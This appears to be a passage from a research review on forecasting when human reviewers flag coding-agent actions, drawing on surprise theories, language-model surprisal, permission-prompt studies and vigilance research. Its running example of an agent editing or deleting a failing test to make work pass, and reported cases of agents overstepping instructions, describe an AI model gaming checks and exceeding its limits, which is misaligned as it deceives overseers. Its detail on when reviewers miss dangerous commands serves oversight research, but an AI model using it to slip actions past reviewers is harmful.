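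They tested a program based on this theory on 18 short scenarios. In one, Rebecca goes for a swim and afterwards notices that her skin has turned red or, in another version, turquoise. Participants in earlier experiments had rated their surprise, and some had written down the first explanation they could think of. The program links the words of these explanations into a graph that leads from the situation to the outcome, and merges words that several explanations share. It predicts more surprise when the graph has more links per word, and less when the explanations reuse words from the scenario. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the average ratings.

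That is a good result for such a crude program, even on only 18 scenarios. But the program can't produce explanations, so it needs people who have already seen the event and tried to explain it. To forecast flags, someone would have to supply likely explanations of an action before the reviewer sees it.

The two theories can predict different numbers of flags. Suppose an agent deletes the shop's test in two otherwise identical sessions, but in one it adds a note explaining that the test was out of date. The surprisal of the deletion is the same in both sessions because it depends on what the developer expected beforehand. The explanation theory predicts less surprise in the session with the note, and therefore fewer flags if more surprise leads to more flags.

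A defender of the probabilistic view can reply that the note is further evidence. With the numbers in the table, the developer's belief that the agent only wants to remove the failure rises from 1% to 36% after the deletion. Suppose an agent that deletes a test while trying to fix the discount would write such a note 80% of the time, and one that only wants to remove the failure would do so 20% of the time. The note then lowers the belief to 12%. Both theories now predict fewer flags, whether or not the note is true.

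Maguire and colleagues raise a harder case, in which two events are equally improbable but only one is surprising. Suppose the developer asks an agent to pick 6 of 45 files at random and check them, and it checks files 1 to 6. Any other set, such as 2, 8, 11, 19, 23 and 38, has the same chance of about one in 8 million, which is a surprisal of 23 bits. Residual information is zero for both sets because no set is more likely than another, yet the developer would probably question only the first.

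Maguire and colleagues' measure, randomness deficiency, can tell the two sets apart:

randomness deficiency(x) = log2(1 / P(x)) − C(x)

C(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x, given the probabilities. "1 to 6" is a short description, so its deficiency is high, while a scattered set has no description much shorter than the list itself. High deficiency means the observer's model treats a patterned outcome as random, which suggests the model is wrong. No program can calculate C exactly, so the researchers wrote a simple substitute that gives shorter descriptions to numbers that are close together.

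The researchers then bought two lottery tickets with random numbers and hid each among four computer-generated sets of numbers that had shorter descriptions. Of 130 students, 64% identified the first real ticket and 66% the second, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People clearly notice patterns of this kind. But the students judged which set was the real ticket, not how surprised they were, and the real ticket was always the least regular set. Someone who suspected that the researchers had constructed the other sets would make the same choice by ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

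Bayesian reasoning also works for the six files if the developer has considered that the agent might be lazy. Suppose they give a 1% chance that it will simply take the first six. Seeing it take files 1 to 6 then raises that probability to almost 100%, a Bayesian surprise of about 6.6 bits, while the scattered set scores close to zero. Maguire and colleagues accept that the two approaches are equivalent "at the limit". In practice, though, a Bayesian program, unlike their measure, needs the lazy agent on its list of possibilities in advance.

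One remedy is to add a score for events that nothing on the list explains. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, describes an observer model with three scores. The first measures how much the observer's beliefs about the agent's goal have changed, the second measures the change in beliefs about the agent's efficiency, and the third covers observations that the model as a whole can't explain. The program converts each score into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three. The third score would register the rock through the window, but if it depends only on how improbable an event is, it can't distinguish files 1 to 6 from a scattered set.

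Maguire and colleagues also distinguish noticing an anomaly from making sense of it. A cloud shaped like a dog catches people's attention, but after a moment's thought their beliefs are unchanged. Which of these matters more for an agent's reviewer may depend on how much time they have. Someone with a few seconds to approve a command can act only on what seems odd, while someone writing a report the next day has had time to look for an explanation.

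### Reading expectations off a language model

Listing the possible goals, actions and costs is manageable for a maze but not for a coding agent, which can write any command. A language model needs no such list because it assigns a probability to any continuation of a text. Builders could give it the agent's trajectory so far and read off the probability of the next command. This works only if the model's probabilities resemble the reviewer's.

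Language models' expectations resemble people's at a coarse level. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 sets of phrases about everyday actions. In one set, baking a cake inside an oven is probable, inside an air fryer is improbable, inside a freezer is impossible, and "inside a sigh" is inconceivable. They asked 50 people to rate how likely each event was from 0 to 100, and calculated the surprisal of the same phrases under five neural language models. Higher surprisal strongly predicted lower ratings. A method that only counted how often word sequences occur did much worse.

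The models' surprisal stops matching people's ratings for the least likely events. People rated impossible events 5.0 on average and inconceivable ones 4.2, with no reliable difference between them. Yet 149 other participants could usually tell the two categories apart when asked to sort the phrases. The models' surprisal also reflected the distinction, averaging higher for inconceivable phrases than for impossible ones. But it varied widely within both categories, while people rated nearly everything in them close to zero.

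For a flag predictor, this suggests that beyond some point, higher surprisal may not make an action seem any less likely to a reviewer. It also suggests that likelihood ratings miss a distinction people notice between events that are impossible and events that make no sense. Reviewers might well react differently to an agent's command that couldn't work than to a meaningless one, even if they call both extremely unlikely.

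Studies of reading have found that better language models give worse estimates of what people expect. People take longer over words they don't expect, so researchers test a model by checking how well its surprisal predicts reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 13 models from two families this way and found that the better a model was at predicting text, the worse its surprisal fitted the reading times. Larger models underestimated how long people spend on names in particular. Oh and Schuler attribute this to memorised text, which lets a model easily predict names that are hard to predict for a reader who has never seen the passage.

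The amount of training matters too. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) compared models at different stages of training. Most models of a modern size fit human reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then their predictions began to move away from people's expectations. Two billion tokens is very little by current standards; one of the models in Hu and colleagues' study was trained on 15 trillion.

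Larger models may still contain more human-like expectations in their inner layers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the state of an inner layer into a prediction of the next word. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) did this for 21 models and compared the predictions with 15 sets of human data. Predictions from inner layers of the larger models fitted the data as well as or better than those of small models.

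The layer that best predicted people's response times depended on the task. For one collection of stories, early layers best predicted how long people took when they pressed a button to reveal each word, while the last layers best predicted how long people took to choose which of two words could continue the same stories. If this carries over to agents, a reviewer who skims a list of commands might need a different observer model from one who deliberates over each approval, though that extrapolates a long way from responses to single words.

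Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object to treating different models' probabilities as interchangeable. They compared three small language models with about 52,000 endings that people suggested for 3,085 unfinished sentences. The proportion of people who suggest a word directly measures how much people expect it, and its highest correlation with any model's probabilities was 0.45. Agreement was worse for words that few people suggested, although this may partly be because proportions based on so few suggestions are unreliable. The weaker agreement matters here because predicting flags depends mostly on unlikely events.

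Two of the models had a correlation of 0.92 with each other. Agreement between language models is therefore weak evidence that either agrees with people. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also found that the models reached their similar predictions through quite different internal steps, so models that agree on ordinary sentences could disagree on unusual material.

### Asking the model for a judgement

Another approach is to question the model. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this in a program that looks for surprising findings in scientific data. The first is to ask the model whether a finding surprises it. The second is to measure how much its belief changes. The program asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, shows it the results of a test, and asks again. If 9 out of 10 answers are "true" before the test and none are afterwards,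 the estimated probability that the hypothesis is true drops from 0.83 to 0.45. The program counts the finding as a surprise because the estimate has crossed 0.5.

Three people with postgraduate training in science or engineering then judged each finding. They were also surprised by 67% of the findings that the program had identified by measuring changes in belief, but by only 11% of those it had identified by asking the model whether it was surprised. A builder could adapt the better method by asking a model whether the agent is doing its task honestly, before and after showing it an action, and comparing its answers.

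The 67% covers only findings that the program selected, so we can't tell from it how many others would have surprised the experts but not the model. When reviewing agents, those would be missed flags. The judges also had specialist training and read finished findings at leisure, which is very different from approving commands one after another.

Asking a model directly worked better in *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026), which is about fiction generated by language models. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, scored how surprising each passage was, given the text before it, on a scale from 0 to 10. Three people rated 63 of the passages on the same scale. The model's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of the three people's ratings, and at between 0.40 and 0.50 with each person's. Ono Filho picked the 63 passages to cover the full range of the model's scores, which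 can inflate these correlations.

The three raters did not agree closely either. The correlations between pairs of them ranged from 0.25 to 0.71, so the model was about as close to each rater as they were to one another. Their overall agreement was 0.30 on one measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed partly because they used the rating scale differently, with average scores ranging from 3.4 to 6.1.

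Differences in how reviewers use the scale matter for predicting flags, though not for ranking actions, because flagging requires a threshold. Two reviewers might rank an agent's actions identically, while one stops twice as many as the other. Disagreement over the order is harder to deal with, since adjusting the threshold can't remove it. The three annotators in Modgil's test never all marked the same action, so an observer model fitted to their average might describe none of them well.

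A second language model's surprise scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Claude's on another sample of passages, so the models' scores again matched each other better than they matched people's. When Claude scored the same 79 passages twice, 91% of the surprise scores were identical, but as Ono Filho stresses, consistency doesn't show that a judge is right. Claude was given only the previous 600 tokens, so when the generated story repeated an older section word for word, Claude could score the repetition as surprising. A judge given only the end of a trajectory would make the same mistake with a command that the reviewer had watched the agent run an hour earlier.

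### Predicting the agent instead of the reviewer

The results on reading times suggest that an observer model could fail by predicting agents better than the reviewer can. Trajectories are the easiest data to collect, and a language model trained on millions of them might predict agents very accurately, but the reviewer hasn't seen those trajectories. Suppose agents edit the test in 30% of cases like the shop's, and the model has learned this. A developer who started using the agent last week might put the chance at 2%. The edit's surprisal is then 1.7 bits for the model and 5.6 bits for the developer, so a flag predictor that uses the model's number will predict approval of an action that surprises the developer.

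A model trained on uneventful steps learns what agents usually do. This matches what a reviewer expects only if the reviewer has watched similar steps and remembers them, which limits the advantage of this training.

Technical knowledge can also make a language model better at predicting what an agent will do but worse at predicting what a reviewer expects. For example, to find out which change broke a test, an agent may switch the whole project back to a series of older versions. A model that has read a lot about programming would give this routine step a fairly high probability, but a junior developer who sees their files change again and again may be surprised and stop the agent.

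The observer model can also overestimate a reviewer's surprise. If it was trained mainly on textbooks and tidy examples, it may rate an edited test as very surprising when a reviewer who sees ten a day barely looks at it. Its training data has to resemble what the reviewer has seen, and training it less or using a smaller model won't ensure that. The findings on early training and inner layers concern the average reader of ordinary prose, so builders would have to repeat those comparisons with reviewers and agent trajectories.

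More directly, researchers could adapt the sentence-completion task by pausing recorded trajectories and asking reviewers to guess the agent's next action. The share of reviewers who name an action would estimate how much they expect it, and builders could adjust a language model until its probabilities match those shares. This would work best for common actions. If 20 reviewers each have a 1% chance of naming some action, there is an 82% chance that none of them will, and then the guesses can't distinguish that action from one a thousand times less likely. For the rarest actions, builders would still depend on the language model's estimates.

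## When does a reviewer flag what is in front of them?

Knowing exactly what a reviewer expects would still not be enough to forecast their flags. A developer who gives a deleted test a 1% chance has to read the command, find it odd and decide that it is worth stopping the agent. The chance of a flag is the product of the chances of these steps:

P(flag) = P(examined) × P(found odd, given examined) × P(reported, given found odd)

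Under the formula, nobody flags what they have not examined. But some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble, and could stop an agent for that reason without reading any of its actions. The formula also leaves out flags on actions that nobody finds odd, such as the pricing change that needed a sign-off. A full predictor would have to add those separately.

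A surprise score helps only with the middle factor, whether a reviewer finds an examined action odd. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's developer examines 40% of an agent's bad actions, finds half of those odd and reports 70% of the odd ones. A colleague examines 20%, finds 90% of those odd and reports 78% of the odd ones. The developer flags 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 14% of bad actions and the colleague flags 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 14%, so counting flags wouldn't distinguish them. But if a new interface made both of them examine every action, the developer's rate would rise to 35% and the colleague's to 70%. A model that estimates interventions directly, as Guo and colleagues' does for web tasks, learns only the product, so it couldn't forecast that change.

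### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In an August 2026 test by Anthropic, 143 of 1,053 professional testers (13.6%) flagged a planted dangerous command by blocking it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The company hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the purpose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

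The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. The classifier therefore blocked 88% of the commands that testers approved, close to its 96% for commands they blocked. If testers had mostly approved commands whose danger was hard to see, the classifier should have done much worse on them. Most of the testers' failures were probably lapses in reading or responding, although a tester who has never used a command may not understand it even when the classifier easily detects the danger.

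The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But late in a session, people rejected only 5% of dangerous commands, barely above the 3% rejection rate for prompts in general. The two rates come from different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but the danger of a command seems to have hardly affected decisions by then.

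The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Unlike with a prompt, the agent submits a plan before it has done any work, describes the work in ordinary language and invites changes. Because of these differences, the rejection rate doesn't by itself show that people read plans and click through prompts. To isolate the effect of the format, someone would have to show reviewers the same action in both forms.

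Many actions never reach a reviewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These actions have no chance of being flagged before they run, however surprising they are.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the results to justify a change it was making. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and knew less than an owner would about which files mattered. Developers guarding their own code might well block more than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful and raised that figure. Anthropic doesn't report how often they blocked harmless prompts, so we can't tell whether the late testers had stopped noticing danger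 or had become reluctant to block anything.

Anthropic was more cautious about replacing people in its earlier post, which calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The version described there missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A human reviewer could likewise find an action odd but wrongly assume that someone had authorised it.

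### Checking without finding the fault

Anyone who read and understood the planted commands could see that they were dangerous. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that a person has to look for. Its 36 participants, all with at least basic Python skills, were asked to build six short functions with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one that visibly failed the supplied checks, and one with a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but was wrong. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

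The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of them, or 39%. The logs show how far they got in each case:

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
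| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after testing the right risk | 26 |
| Fixed it another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

One task was to add up the charges on gym members' accounts. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would expose this. A participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund, and notice that the total wasn't zero. Nine of the 12 people who had this defect fixed it. Another function merged back-to-back classes because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", and only one of 12 people fixed it. The shop's discount code had nearly the same mistake.

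These counts give very different values for the factors depending on what "examined" means. If any check beyond the compulsory one counts, participants examined 92% of the defective functions (65 of 71) and found the defect in 49% of those. If only a check that could have exposed the defect counts, they examined 52% (37 of 71) and found the defect in 86%. (Both calculations assume that people recognised the two defects they fixed another way.) A company that logs only whether reviewers opened a file would therefore overestimate how much they examine and underestimate how well they judge what they see. The last factor is 88% under either definition, but it measures whether people fixed the defect, which takes more skill than reporting it.

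Asking reviewers how sure they are would not reveal most of the failures. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed or failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Gaze and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish between these two groups of tasks.

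Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although they were no more likely to make extra checks (about 92% in both rounds). The share of tasks in which they produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and they recognised that evidence in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15. After allowing for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically reliable, but those in the choice of checks were not. One participant said the results suggested "a trap in the questions", but participants had also had more practice by then, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from expecting faults.

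A visible failure may have a similar but shorter-lived effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Shortcuts and the cost of objecting

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues help explain why so much checking is generic. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning the work with them, watching them work (rarely) and reviewing the result. When reviewing, they relied on shortcuts. They skimmed, trusted test results, treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and deferred to the agent on subjects they didn't know.

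A reviewer who relies on the plan is less likely to examine the actions themselves. One developer read the plan and the outcome but said of the steps, "I don't care what it does in between." If the agreed plan for the shop was to correct the discount rule but the agent edited the test instead, such a reviewer could easily miss the substitution.

Reviewers who defer to the agent are less likely to find anything odd, even when they examine everything. Another developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Someone with no particular expectations about the code is unlikely to be surprised by what the agent does. An observer model based on an expert's expectations would forecast flags that this developer could never raise.

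Objecting also takes time. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Others felt they had to reread all the code after each fix, in case the agent had changed something else. A developer who notices a small oddity at the end of a long review may reasonably decide not to flag it. Changing a plan takes much less time, which may partly explain why people reject so many plans.

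How much the developers examined depended on the stakes. One approved every line of code that other teams relied on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Interviews can't show how often people do either, and these developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Still, the accounts suggest that one person's flag rate could vary greatly between projects.

### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

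Most actions by a working agent are harmless, and people are more likely to miss something simply because it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in early experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

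In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

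How common cancer was wasn't the only difference between the clinic and the laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because they would expect radiologists to try harder when they thought the patients were real. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it fits the usual pattern of people needing stronger evidence before reporting something rare.

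Rarity seems to affect all three factors in the chance of a flag. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare. Their minds may also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

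People also judge what they do see differently when danger is rare. Suppose a command has a suspicious feature that is 20 times as common in dangerous commands as in safe ones. The command has a 95% chance of being dangerous if half of all commands are, but only a 17% chance if one in a hundred is. So a reviewer can be right to find the same feature less worrying when danger is rare.

People also sometimes notice a target but give the wrong answer because they respond too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that this explained many misses of rare targets, and that participants caught these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A reviewer used to pressing "approve" could easily make the same mistake, and a correction comes too late if the command runs immediately.

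Whether a reviewer should report a suspicious command also depends on the cost of objecting. If C is the cost of stopping a safe command and H is the cost of letting a dangerous one run, stopping it is worthwhile when

P(dangerous) > C / (C + H)

Suppose a command has a 17% chance of being dangerous, and the damage would take 200 minutes to repair. If a needless stop wastes 10 minutes, the threshold for stopping is about 5%, so the reviewer should stop the command. If a needless stop wastes 60 minutes because it means restarting the agent and rereading its work, the threshold is 23%, so the reviewer should let the command run. The reviewer is equally surprised in both cases.

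Rare actions therefore pose a problem for any predictor based on surprisal. The formula scores the rarest actions highest, but people searching for targets are especially likely to miss the rarest ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Both patterns can hold if people are surprised by an item only after they recognise it. This suggests that a predictor should first estimate whether the reviewer will take in the action, and only then apply the surprise score.

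It is unclear how far these results apply to reviewers of agents. A reviewer reading a long trajectory has to find a harmful action among many others, much as a baggage screener has to find a gun among other objects, but a permission prompt shows one command by itself. Feedback matters too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they learned whether each answer was right. Reviewers of agents get patchy feedback, because approving a harmless action causes no trouble and approving a harmful one may cause none for weeks.

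The decline over a session resembles what psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people became less likely to notice brief signals the longer they watched. The decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. But a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, so reviewers can't miss it by looking away for a second. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that may fit reviewers better, that much of the decline comes from people demanding stronger evidence rather than becoming less able to detect the signal.

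Recent experience can also make people more alert. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, with threats common only in the fourth. The screeners detected threats better in that set, and they still did better in the fifth than in the first three, although threats were rare again. A whole set of dangerous bags may have a more lasting effect than the single visible failure in the coding study.

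### What to add to the surprise score

A flag predictor needs information about the reviewer's situation as well as the action. The reviewer's position in the session is the easiest to add, because the harness can count prompts. In Anthropic's test, a predictor fitted only to early prompts would have forecast more than three times as many flags as reviewers raised after the fiftieth prompt. The harness can also record how recently the reviewer caught a fault.

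The format of the request determines what the reviewer can examine. The predictor's inputs should include whether the action appears in a plan, in its own prompt, or among hundreds of changed lines, or is never shown because a rule has already approved it. The burden of objecting is harder to measure, but the builders could estimate it from how much work a restart would lose and how much code the reviewer would have to reread.

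The evidence on workload is weaker. Several of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less when they were in a hurry, and developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study complained about the volume of code. Neither study varied the workload while keeping everything else the same, so builders would have to measure its effect themselves, for instance by comparing days with few requests to days with many.

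These factors multiply, so adding them as separate bonuses and penalties would be a mistake. Suppose a reviewer reports everything they find odd, and a more surprising action raises the chance of finding it odd from 20% to 90%. If the reviewer examines 80% of actions, the flag rate rises from 16% to 72%. If they examine 5%, it rises from 1% to 4.5%. A surprise score that looks excellent in a trial with fresh reviewers could therefore look nearly useless when reviewers are tired and examine few actions.

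Builders need more than a record of flags to estimate the factors separately. They could plant harmless imitations of bad actions, as Anthropic did, and then ask reviewers what they noticed. A short delay with an undo button would show how often people approve by mistake. The time a prompt spends on the screen would help show whether anyone read it. This time is known only after the reviewer answers, so builders can use it to fit the predictor but not as an input to the forecast.

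## How well have surprise and intervention been forecast so far?

Only a few projects have forecast surprise or intervention and compared the forecast with what people did. None studied reviewers of coding agents. They also predicted different things, including an operator's plan, a player's opinion of a move, a driver's reaction time and a web user's decision to step in, so success at predicting one is weak evidence of success at predicting another.

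### Explaining a robot's path before it surprises anyone

In 2015, Reitter and colleagues described an early system for forecasting an overseer's surprise and acting on the forecast. An operator monitors a simulated robot as it explores rooms of office furniture, while doing a second task that takes up their visual attention. The researchers worried that surprised operators would stop trusting the robot and start to micromanage it.

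The forecast comes from a model of how people plan routes, written in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking. Starting from the robot's position, the model repeatedly picks the available straight line that ends closest to the goal, until it reaches the goal, and backtracks if it gets stuck. The resulting path isn't always the shortest, but the aim is to match the operator's plan. When the robot leaves the predicted path, the system assumes that the operator may be surprised, and the robot explains itself. It might say that it is driving round glass it has seen on the floor.

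In the experiment's four conditions, the robot gave no explanations, explained itself only when the operator asked, gave detailed explanations all the time, or explained itself only when the model detected likely surprise. Reitter and colleagues expected operators to do best at both tasks in the model-driven condition. Comparing that condition with constant explanation would show whether explaining selectively helps. To show that the forecast itself helps, they would also have needed a condition in which the robot gave equally few explanations at random moments.

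The design of the experiment, which had 40 participants, was published before the experiment had finished, and the results don't appear to have been published since. The route model had already predicted well the paths that operators planned for teams of 4, 8 or 12 robots. So there is evidence that the model predicts operators' plans, but none that a departure from the plan surprises the operator.

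They also planned a second experiment because more trust isn't always better. In it, a poorly performing robot would drive around harmless glass but straight into water it should have avoided. A fluent explanation could lead the operator to skip a necessary correction.

Rosenthal and Carter (2021) ran a similar experiment, in which supervisors had their own task to do while a robot worked. Explaining what the robot would do helped counteract the effect of the robot being new to them. But the experiment compared explanations with no explanations, so it doesn't test whether forecasting surprise is a good way to decide when to give one.

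*Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, 2012) describes JamBayes, a service that told more than 2,500 people at Microsoft about traffic jams around Seattle and forecast when traffic would surprise them. A simple model stood in for commuters' expectations, using only information they would have, such as the time, the day of the week and the weather. The service counted the current traffic at a bottleneck as surprising if this model gave it a probability of 10% or less. A second model, which had much more information, learned to predict these surprises 30 minutes ahead. For example, it learned that an accident at one bottleneck could leave the road across Lake Washington surprisingly empty half an hour later.

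For many bottlenecks, the service could catch about half of the surprises while raising a false alarm in about 5% of ordinary cases. If 5% of all cases were surprising, about a third of its alarms would be correct. However, the researchers never asked commuters what surprised them, so these figures apply only to surprises as defined by the simple model. The division of labour is still useful for forecasting flags because it separates the program's information about the agent from what the reviewer knows.

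### Unexpected moves in a card game

For the master's thesis *Expect the unexpected*, Kerstholt (2023) had 25 participants play a cooperative card game with a small humanoid robot and a computer player called Jarvis. Each player had a goal, such as winning three eights, and the group won only if all three goals were met. The artificial players occasionally made deliberate mistakes. After each game, participants were shown a selection of moves and asked whether they had agreed with each one and whether they had felt strongly about it. The answers gave 162 unexpected moves and 527 expected ones. Because the questions asked about agreement, these labels may be closer to objections than to surprise, which would make them more relevant to flags.

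The observer model was a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each game state to the next. A state recorded whose turn it was and how far each goal had progressed, but not which cards the players held. If a move's probability was below a threshold, the program predicted that the participant would find it unexpected.

Kerstholt built one version from games that computer players had played against themselves. The players used four strategies, each with ten rates of random mistakes, and the program chose whichever of the 40 resulting tables best fitted the participant's own moves. This choice assumes that people expect others to play as they themselves do. Another version learned from the games of the other 24 participants.

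Kerstholt scored both with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that the program catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Weighted F1 is the average of the separate F1 scores for unexpected and expected moves, weighted by how common each kind is.

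The version trained on computer play had a weighted F1 of 0.53, about what tossing a coin would achieve. The version trained on human play had 0.65. That looks like progress, but a program that called every move expected would have scored 0.66, because more than three quarters of the moves were expected. The threshold also made a large difference to the version trained on human play:

| Threshold | Weighted F1 | Unexpected moves caught | Alarms that were right |
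|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 29% | 37% |
| 0.65 (Kerstholt's choice) | 0.65 | 38% | 27% |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 78% | 23% |
| Always "expected" | 0.66 | 0% | no alarms |

Since 24% of the moves were unexpected, random alarms would be right 24% of the time. At Kerstholt's threshold, the program barely improved on that. At 0.50 it did clearly better, so the probabilities seem to carry some information about people's reactions. But picking the best threshold after seeing the results overstates the program's performance. A fair test would set the threshold beforehand, using data from other players.

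Results also varied greatly from person to person. The version trained on computer play classified almost every move as expected for some participants and as unexpected for others. Kerstholt suggests that some games reached rare states in which the program rated every move as improbable. A person adapts after a few odd moves, but the program couldn't update its table.

The same version predicted about three quarters of the moves in simulated games, but it did no better than chance at predicting which of the artificial players' moves people would find unexpected. An observer model trained only on agents' trajectories could fail in the same way.

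### Interventions in web tasks

Guo and colleagues predicted interventions, which are closer to flags than opinions about card moves are. The dataset, CowCorpus (February 2026), contains 400 web trajectories. Each of the 20 participants completed ten set tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the participant could let it continue, pause it or take over. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so some interventions may be missing from the data.

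The researchers grouped the participants into four styles by how often they intervened, how much they then did themselves, how late they stepped in and whether they handed control back. Hands-off users let the agent finish almost everything. Takeover users stepped in rarely and usually late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. Hands-on users intervened often and alternated with the agent. Collaborative users made short, early corrections and then handed control back.

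The paper reports that training on these data improved prediction accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the same language models before training. The published rates imply that the test set has 251 steps and that people intervened at 37 of them.

| Predictor | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms (in 214 other steps) | Accuracy | F1 for interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict one | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0 |
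| Always predict one | 37 | 214 | 0.147 | 0.257 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained on these data | 34 | 188 | 0.239 | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on them | 8 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 0.641 | 0.318 |

Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention in almost every case. Nearly all of its gain in accuracy came from learning to predict interventions less often. After training, it was exactly as accurate as a program that never predicts an intervention, because it correctly predicted 8 interventions but also raised 8 false alarms.

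The trained model's alarms were still more accurate than chance. Half of its 16 alarms were right, compared with about 15% expected from random alarms. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions, and with so few cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 37%. Gemini, which was not trained on the data, had a slightly higher F1 because it caught many more interventions, though it also raised far more false alarms.

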